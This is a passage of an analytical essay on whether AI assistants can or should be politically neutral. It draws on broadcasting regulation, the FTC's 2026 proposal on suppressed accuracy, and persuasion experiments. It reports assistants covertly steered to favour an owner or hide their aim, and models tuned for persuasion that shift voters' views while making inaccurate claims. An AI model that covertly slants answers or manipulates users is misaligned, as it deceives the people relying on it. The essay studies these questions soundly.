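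Format labels are also a crude measure. The FCC relaxed its guidelines on news and public affairs for radio in 1981, and a music station that then dropped its hourly news would have kept the same label. The count also doesn't show whether listeners heard more sides. Much of the new talk was conservative, and a defender of the doctrine could accept the study's figures and still complain that fewer listeners heard an opposing view. The study is fairly good evidence that the doctrine discouraged some talk, but it doesn't show whether listeners were better informed without the doctrine.

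### Britain's rules for broadcasters

Britain has required impartiality from commercial television since the 1950s. Its newspapers are free to be partisan, and many are. The regulator, Ofcom, requires "due impartiality" in news on every licensed channel, and in other programmes that deal with political or industrial controversy or current public policy. "Due" means appropriate to the subject, so a broadcaster need not give every view equal time. Outside the news, a broadcaster can balance one programme with another in the same series. The owner of a channel may not use it to air opinions on public policy, a restriction much like the American rule of 1941.

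Ofcom has used its powers against channels with very different politics. In 2019 it fined RT, the Russian state broadcaster, £200,000 for breaches that included its coverage of the war in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. In 2024 it fined GB News, a right-leaning channel, £100,000 for an hour-long programme in which voters questioned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with little challenge or opposing opinion.

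Even an experienced regulator can have trouble with the definitions. Ofcom does not normally allow politicians to present the news, and it ruled that the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg had done so on his GB News programme. The High Court quashed two such rulings in 2025 because Ofcom had applied the rule for news programmes to a current affairs programme. That distinction is similar to the one between a story and an analysis, which Tuchman's editors could not define.

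The British system suggests that a democracy can require impartiality without silencing political broadcasting, since GB News remains on the air. But Ofcom operates independently of ministers, can examine a recording of what every viewer saw, and works in a country without a First Amendment. An American agency that tried to police the neutrality of AI assistants would have none of these advantages.

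### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has more freedom when it is the customer. The executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. It also listed critical race theory and unconscious bias, among other ideas, as distortions.

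In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, post-training, tests for bias and changes made by other companies. The guidance sets no minimum score for models, so a vendor mostly has to supply documents. But the office also told agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so a false assurance could be costly.

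In June 2026, the government proposed a standard clause for federal contracts. Szóka and colleagues quote it as requiring a "neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". This is much easier to defend than a rule for the whole market, because a government may decide what its own staff use. A developer could also use a separate system prompt for federal customers and leave the public version unchanged. But if the developer retrained its main model to satisfy the government, everyone else would get the government's version of neutrality too.

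### The theory of suppressed accuracy

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, argued in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that secretly steering an AI system could be a deceptive business practice, which Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits. This theory would cover assistants sold to the public.

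AI companies promote their products as tools for solving problems. The FTC takes this as a promise, stated or implied, to aim for the best possible answer, and customers come to expect that. Suppose a company wants higher minimum wages and trains its assistant to report only the lowest estimates of job losses. When a user asks how many jobs a higher wage would eliminate, the assistant serves the company's aim instead of the user's, and the user has no way of knowing. The FTC argues that the company may therefore have deceived the user, whatever its motive.

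Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposed policy generally excludes hallucinations, the unintended false statements that models produce because of technical limits. The FTC also accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them truthfully that its model puts other aims ahead of theirs. The company can't bury this notice in the terms of service, and the notice must be more prominent and persistent the more an answer departs from what users expect.

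The FTC also applied its theory to state laws. In announcing the proposal, it singled out a Colorado law on AI discrimination, which it said appeared to make companies alter their models' output to suit the state's ideology (FTC, 2026). It suggested that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it in this way. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that, as a result, training a chatbot not to discriminate against particular groups might be illegal.

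Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments, and the public had until 31 July to send them. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC document as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final statement would only set out how the FTC interprets the law, and the FTC would still have to persuade a court to accept that interpretation.

### The case for the proposal

The strongest example in favor of the proposal is Grok, which xAI advertised as seeking the truth. While the hidden instruction of February 2025 protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump, users who asked about either man were not getting what xAI had offered them. Szóka and colleagues argue that customers can compare assistants and switch if they dislike the slant, but that is hard to do when they have no reason to suspect one.

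Some comments supported the FTC on similar grounds. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, called the proposal an important step but wanted the FTC to go further and have assistants tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile states. Such a label would at least state a checkable fact about a source, and the FTC would not have to decide whether the answer was biased. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed also thought the concern was genuine and several parts of the proposal were legally sound, but found that others departed significantly from the FTC's established approach.

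### Who would judge the answers

Most of the objections concern how the FTC would enforce its theory. In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked it to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman, refused because he saw no way to assess the petition "without evaluating the content of the news at issue". Szóka and colleagues, who recount this episode for the free-market think tank TechFreedom, argue that the same applies to an assistant. If a seller claims, as one did, that a book's diabetes plan requires no change of diet, the FTC can check the plan, but to check whether an assistant is objective it would have to decide what an objective answer would be.

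The Supreme Court discussed a closely related problem in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies could remove or demote posts, and Texas said it wanted to correct a bias against conservatives. The majority held that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression, much like a newspaper editor's work in *Tornillo*, and that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" it. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two digital rights groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, applies this reasoning to AI. The groups regard an assistant's answers as the product of editorial judgement because developers choose the training text, the answers that raters should prefer and the system prompt. They add that there is no unsteered model for the FTC to restore, because a model without post-training is barely usable.

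*Moody* does not fully settle the question. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts and said it was not deciding about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment would protect a platform that left its decisions to an AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case over a teenager's suicide, was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But the FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering, where a human editorial choice is easiest to find, so the more clearly the FTC proved that a company meant to slant its answers, the more the company would look like a newspaper editor.

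The FTC would reply that it polices claims about a model, not the model's output. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) agrees that this describes the FTC's legal analysis, but he thinks its rhetoric suggests otherwise. Moriarty is a privacy lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, a Democrat. On his reading, a company could lawfully make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked if it never claimed or implied the opposite.

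Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, do not think this distinction would work in practice. They share the FTC's worry about fifty different state laws, and their think tank, R Street, favours free markets. But they argue that to prove a company had misdescribed its model's ideology, the government would have to judge whether the model's answers matched the description. They also compare assistants to video games, which can express political values without a warning. This comparison is weaker, since people don't usually consult a game to find out how many jobs a law would eliminate.

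There is little evidence about what customers expect. The FTC concluded that people overwhelmingly trust AI systems to pursue their aims, relying on an article about an Anthropic study that found users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues point out that users may have been busy or lazy. They also regard phrases such as "truth-seeking" as puffery, the vague boasting that advertising law generally ignores. That is reasonable for a slogan, but less so for a long published specification with worked examples.

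### Whose idea of accuracy

The FTC's examples of distortion all come from one side. They include a developer who corrects "historical injustices" in the facts or pursues "so-called 'equity'", but not one who protects its owner from criticism. The three digital rights groups note that the FTC took no action against xAI over Grok's altered instructions, and that the Defense Department gave the company a $200 million contract shortly after Grok had praised Hitler. By contrast, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February 2026, and his administration ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The dispute with Anthropic was largely about limits on military use, so it is poor evidence of how the FTC would treat a slanted answer.

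A stronger concern is that officials may be wrong about the facts. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal agency, now says that claim is not evidence-based. If the FTC took the same view, it could treat an accurate answer about vaccines as a distortion, or demand the false balance that newspapers spent years learning to avoid. An FTC with different politics could use the same power over answers about climate change or gender. The Fairness Doctrine's history suggests that both parties would be tempted to use this power.

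The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks why the theory would stop at AI. *The New York Times* promises "all the news that's fit to print", and many readers think it breaks that promise. According to Cato, the FTC already warned Apple News in February 2026, on very similar grounds, that its selection of stories could deceive users.

These critics argue that disclosure does not remove the constitutional problem. American law lets the government require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a list of ingredients. A notice that an assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither factual nor uncontroversial, because a developer who altered a model presumably thought the change improved its answers. The digital rights groups suggest requiring companies to publish their system prompts instead. These prompts already exist, so the requirement would not force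 anyone to confess to a bias. It would have exposed the February 2025 instruction to Grok, but not a slant that a company had trained into a model.

The objection in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) is mainly about state law. EPIC argues that a reasonable customer expects companies to obey the law, so complying with a state's rules against discrimination can't deceive anyone. It also argues that an agency can't override state laws with a policy statement, since only Congress could give it that power. The Colorado law mostly concerns decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, and has little to do with how a chatbot discusses politics. Moriarty adds that a company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by disclosing what it had done, which leaves very little conflict between them.

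### The promise as a hook

Under the FTC's theory, a company that sells its assistant as a progressive voice has probably deceived nobody if the assistant gives a one-sided answer in favour of a higher minimum wage. It told customers what they were getting. A company that describes its assistant as objective risks liability for the same answer, because it claimed to be neutral. Libel law has a similar asymmetry, since people can sue over a false statement of fact but generally not over an opinion.

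Silence would not help the second company much. Moriarty explains that the FTC treats every AI product as implying neutrality unless the company clearly disclaims it. He compares this with an older case about tractors, in which the FTC itself refused to treat silence about a danger as deception because that theory would have had almost no limits. Openly stating a viewpoint carries some risk too, since a customer who chose Gab's Arya for its conservative principles might also call its left-leaning answers deceptive.

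Federal purchasing rules require a developer that wants government business to promise neutrality, and the FTC could then hold its public product to a similar promise. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC should not be able to rely on such promises. The agency normally presumes that an advertising claim matters to customers because the company chose to make it, but a company that makes a claim to qualify for a contract has not chosen it freely.

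When Adolph Ochs promised impartial news in 1896, readers could cancel their subscriptions, but no agency could sue him for preferring the Gold Democrats. OpenAI has published a far more detailed promise, and the FTC could quote each detail against the company. A cautious lawyer might advise it to publish less. If developers made their specifications vaguer to avoid lawsuits, users who received a lopsided answer could no longer point to the rule it broke.

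## Openly declared viewpoints as an alternative

An AI company could state its views instead of promising neutrality, and let people take them into account. Critics of objectivity proposed the same approach to journalists years before ChatGPT existed.

At the 2004 Democratic convention, the writer David Weinberger asked Walter Mears, a Pulitzer Prize-winning reporter, whom he supported for president. Mears replied that if he told, nobody could trust what he wrote. Weinberger answered that his own blog could not be trusted unless he disclosed his choice. In *Transparency is the new objectivity* (2009), a post on his site Joho the Blog, Weinberger argued that readers take a claim to objectivity as a sign that they need not inquire further. He thought this made sense in print, where following up a footnote takes time and often fails. A web page can link to its sources, so a reporter can show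 the evidence and values behind a report, and readers can correct for the bias.

This proposal calls for reporters to disclose both their sources and how they vote. A link to the source lets readers check whether a claim about the minimum wage rests on a good study. Knowing how the reporter voted doesn't help with that, though it may suggest where to look for mistakes.

Jay Rosen developed the idea of a published statement of viewpoint in *The “here’s where we’re coming from” statement in journalism* (2021). His main example was Casey Newton, who uses the website of his newsletter, Platformer, to list eleven conclusions he has reached about technology companies and democracy. *The Dispatch* tells readers that it does not apologise for its conservatism. ProPublica takes no party's side but says it wants its investigations to bring about reform. Rosen admits that such a statement changes nothing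 by itself, and wants newsrooms to combine it with prompt corrections, published documents and explanations of how they did the work.

Some readers who commented on Rosen's post disliked the idea. One wanted facts so that he could make up his own mind, and expected declared opinions to turn each story into a story about the journalist. Lyon raises a harder objection in *Why the News Can Never Be Neutral*. If a Western reporter and the Russian broadcaster RT were both honest about their standpoints, their accounts of the war in Ukraine would still contradict each other, and readers would still need a way to choose. She suggests asking which account explains more with fewer contradictions. Much as Lippmann wanted, this gives readers a method for testing claims, which they need whether or not reporters declare their politics.

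### A press of many parties

The older case for partisan newspapers depended more on the number of papers than on each paper's honesty. In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville reported that Americans thought the only way to neutralise the influence of newspapers was to multiply them. John Stuart Mill gave another reason in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people should hear an argument from someone who believes it and will defend it as well as they can, because a teacher who summarises an opponent's case tends to understate its strength. By this standard, two party papers could serve a reader better than one balanced report.

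Partisan papers also seem to have changed few votes. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson (2011) studied American counties where daily papers opened or closed. They found that an additional paper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, but found no evidence that partisan papers changed the parties' vote shares. One possible reason is that people bought papers they already agreed with.

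However, readers could not tell from a party label what a paper had left out. Readers of the pro-Grant papers that ignored the Crédit Mobilier letter had to buy the other side's paper to learn about it.

### Do readers trust journalists who disclose more?

Experiments give little support to the idea that disclosure reliably raises trust. In *Readers value objectivity over transparency*, Tandoc and Thomas tested articles on 222 people, who found objective articles more credible than opinionated ones and articles without transparency more credible than transparent ones. Koliska (2022), in *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online*, ran two experiments and found that transparency in its current form may not increase trust. His participants said they valued transparency but had trouble noticing and remembering it, so part of the problem may be that readers overlook it.

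Disclosures about the article have had more encouraging results than disclosures about the reporter's politics. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) describes a University of Texas study in which a box explaining how a journalist had approached the story increased trust in the news organisation. In *The effects of transparency cues on news source credibility online*, Otis (2022) showed 389 people headlines with and without an "opinion" label. The labels made the news brands more credible to people of both parties, apparently because they helped people tell opinion from news, a separation newspapers had maintained for decades without reporters disclosing their politics.

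*In Diversity We Trust?* (DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul, 2025) came closer to testing Rosen's proposal. Participants learned the political make-up of a newsroom's staff, and this affected their trust. But PsyPost points out that the outlet was hypothetical and participants read none of its articles.

People who practise disclosure report better results. Newton says many readers have told him his statement makes them trust him more. A reporter at the openly left-leaning Colorado Times Recorder wrote in July 2026 that it has more conservative readers than one might guess, because they assume most news comes from the left and like an outlet that admits it. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who chose to keep reading. Short experiments also cannot show how trust in a declared viewpoint develops over years.

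### Assistants with a political identity

An AI company can declare a viewpoint too, but its assistant's answers may not match it. Elon Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" rivals, yet in *The Washington Post*'s test, both Grok and Arya, which Gab labels conservative, leaned left more often than right. A conservative who trusted Arya's label would have adjusted for a slant to the right, when its answers more often leaned left. An assistant's lean can also change quickly, as Grok's did when xAI edited its instructions in July 2025.

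Developers can give a model a more reliable lean by training it. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado trained an older OpenAI model on right-leaning answers for less than $300 in computing costs. The result, RightWingGPT, scored on the right in political quizzes on which ChatGPT scored on the left. Such quizzes are a weak test, but the price suggests that small organisations could afford to offer assistants with a viewpoint.

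A company could instead let each user choose the assistant's viewpoint. In February 2023, OpenAI said it wanted people to be able to define their assistant's values within broad limits, but warned that extreme customisation could produce assistants that merely amplify what people already believe. Tailoring a model's arguments to a user's views does not seem to make them much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalised arguments shifted opinions by about 0.4 percentage points more than general ones. The greater risk is that users would choose an assistant that shares their views and seldom hear opposing ones.

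Researchers have also tried to make one model represent many groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Suppose 60% of a population wants a higher minimum wage and 40% does not. An "Overton" model presents all the reasonable positions in one answer. A "steerable" model argues from whichever position the user selects. A "distributional" model matches the population, supporting the increase in about 60% of its answers and opposing it in about 40%. This last model may be useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a poor assistant because each user would get a one-sided answer chosen by chance.

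The Overton approach requires counting the positions an answer covers. Stray and colleagues object that this count always rises when an answer includes another view, even if the addition makes the answer harder to read or loses another group's approval.

### How far a conversation moves people

The case for declared viewpoints is stronger if undeclared ones influence people, as an early experiment suggested they do. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered American voters during the 2024 presidential campaign. Of the participants, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, while the others wrote their own thoughts. All three models favoured Biden, although nobody had told them to persuade anyone.

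Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. If each person had voted for the candidate they gave more points, his lead would have risen from 0.7% to 4.6%. The lead grew more than the average because 24% of those who had split their points evenly moved towards Biden, and even a small move counted as a vote for him. Compared with the writing group, the three models added between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

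Llama 3 leaned most towards Biden but moved Trump supporters the least, by 0.8 points, while GPT-4 Turbo leaned least and moved them by 3.3 points. Some Trump supporters complained about an obvious lean. The models also differed in other ways, but the pattern would make sense if people resist a slant more when they can see it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning bias. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6.

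The other task covered obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In two of the four comparisons, a model that shared participants' politics moved them further in their party's direction than the neutral model did. This is limited evidence that an assistant set to a user's politics could make that user more partisan.

Later experiments used models instructed to persuade. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations moved support by about two or three points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement does, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris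 model, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and the shifts averaged about ten points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest study, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The more persuasive of two versions of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 percentage points relative to a control group, and Grok 3 shifted them by 9.1. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which suggests a biased assistant could influence people more than a biased article of that length.

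Facts were more persuasive than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. An assistant can therefore be most persuasive while sounding like an impersonal reporter. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

All these experiments probably overstate real-world effects. Participants were paid to take part, whereas real users can close the window. Few participants could hear a reply from the other side.

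### Does knowing about the bias protect people?

Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), but it still shifted their views. This shows that such knowledge does not fully protect people from persuasion, but not whether it reduces the effect. Three experiments published in 2026 varied what people knew.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a campaign's policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a label identifying the content as AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim.

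In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) studied 3,208 Americans. They warned some participants that AI models can be told to persuade and may present only one side. In one of their two studies, they also told some participants which side the model would argue for.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison used ChatGPT to correct economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party.

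| Experiment | What people knew | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | They noticed the bias themselves (54% did) | No significant difference |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content was AI-generated | Practically none (13.1 points, against 12.6 without a notice) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim and instructions | Fell to 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be told to persuade | Fell by about 46% |
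| Orchinik and Rand | The same, plus the direction | No significant further fall |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The model was biased against their party | Fell by up to 28% |

The AI label failed because at least 98% of participants in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Fisher's result is weaker evidence, because people who noticed the bias may have differed from those who didn't, and the groups were small.

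Knowing that a model was trying to persuade them seems to have protected people more than knowing which side it was on. If so, labeling an assistant "conservative" might protect its users less than warning them that it will try to change their minds. But Orchinik and Rand's second study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from naming the side. None of these experiments tested an assistant that people had chosen for its politics, and those people might welcome the persuasion.

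DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also shows a drawback of warnings. ChatGPT was giving people the consensus view of economists, and the warning made them less willing to accept it. Among people who had firmly held a misconception, 34% of those who got no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22% of those who got the strongest one. People who were warned argued with the chatbot more rather than ignoring it. A declared viewpoint would act as a permanent warning to everyone on the other side, making them doubt the assistant's accurate answers as well as its slanted ones.

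### Thousands of newspapers, a few assistants

Tocqueville's remedy needs many suppliers. The United States had about 2,200 daily newspapers and many thousands of weeklies in 1900. Most readers could choose only among local papers, but the journalism scholar Raymond Nixon found that in 1910 more than half of the cities with a daily newspaper had competing dailies.

The market for AI assistants is far more concentrated. At the start of 2026, the web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about two-thirds of visits to the websites of AI assistants, and Gemini about a fifth. These figures leave out phone apps and the AI answers on search pages, and ChatGPT's share had been falling. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the market shares. These two shares alone give (2/3)² + (1/5)² ≈ 0.48. By this measure, the whole country's market for assistants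 was about as concentrated as the newspaper market in a town with two papers of equal size, which would score 0.50.

With so few suppliers, opposite slants might not cancel out. Suppose an assistant with two-thirds of users moves them two points to the left, and its rivals move everyone else two points to the right. The average user moves about 0.7 points to the left (2 × (2/3 − 1/3)). If people chose assistants that shared their politics, the average might not move at all, but the two sides would move further apart.

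There can still be more viewpoints than models, though. In 1900, thousands of country weeklies bought preprinted pages from a few syndicates and added their own local news and opinions. A party or a church could similarly build an assistant on another company's model. The technology is cheap enough. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o, by adding a second model that picked its most persuasive replies. But a campaign that doesn't declare its viewpoint could use the same methods.

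Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everyone trusts, and their finding that balance reduces approval only slightly gives this preference some support. But they accept good arguments for assistants built for advocacy, and want widely trusted models to exist alongside them. They also mention that a mediator with open ties to one side can sometimes settle a conflict, so an assistant might be able to declare a viewpoint and still earn its opponents' trust.

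A shared assistant has a weakness that Tocqueville's newspapers did not. If it omits an argument or gets a fact wrong, nearly everyone gets the same omission or error, and no rival with a large audience has a reason to point it out.

### A neutral default that users can change

A neutral default that users can override is a middle option between one neutral assistant and many partisan ones. A student who asks for a one-sided essay knows it will be one-sided, and her request affects nobody else. She can also ask for the opposite case a minute later, which is easier than buying a second newspaper.

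This works less well when a business or campaign changes the setting in a system prompt, where users can't see it. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI. That kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model, because those rules require an advertisement to name its sponsor. They also want outsiders to be able to audit such notices, since a campaign could lie about its purpose.

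The company still chooses the default, and people who never change it will get the company's idea of neutrality. A developer could publish the measured lean of that default next to its promise to be neutral. Users could then see, for example, that the public finds its answers on immigration slightly to the left. Nieman Lab's *On transparency, objectivity, and the near occasion of subjectivity* (2009) asked soon after Weinberger's post why journalists couldn't aim for both objectivity and transparency. Weinberger thought anyone who claims to be objective should be willing to show the sources, disagreements and assumptions behind the claim.
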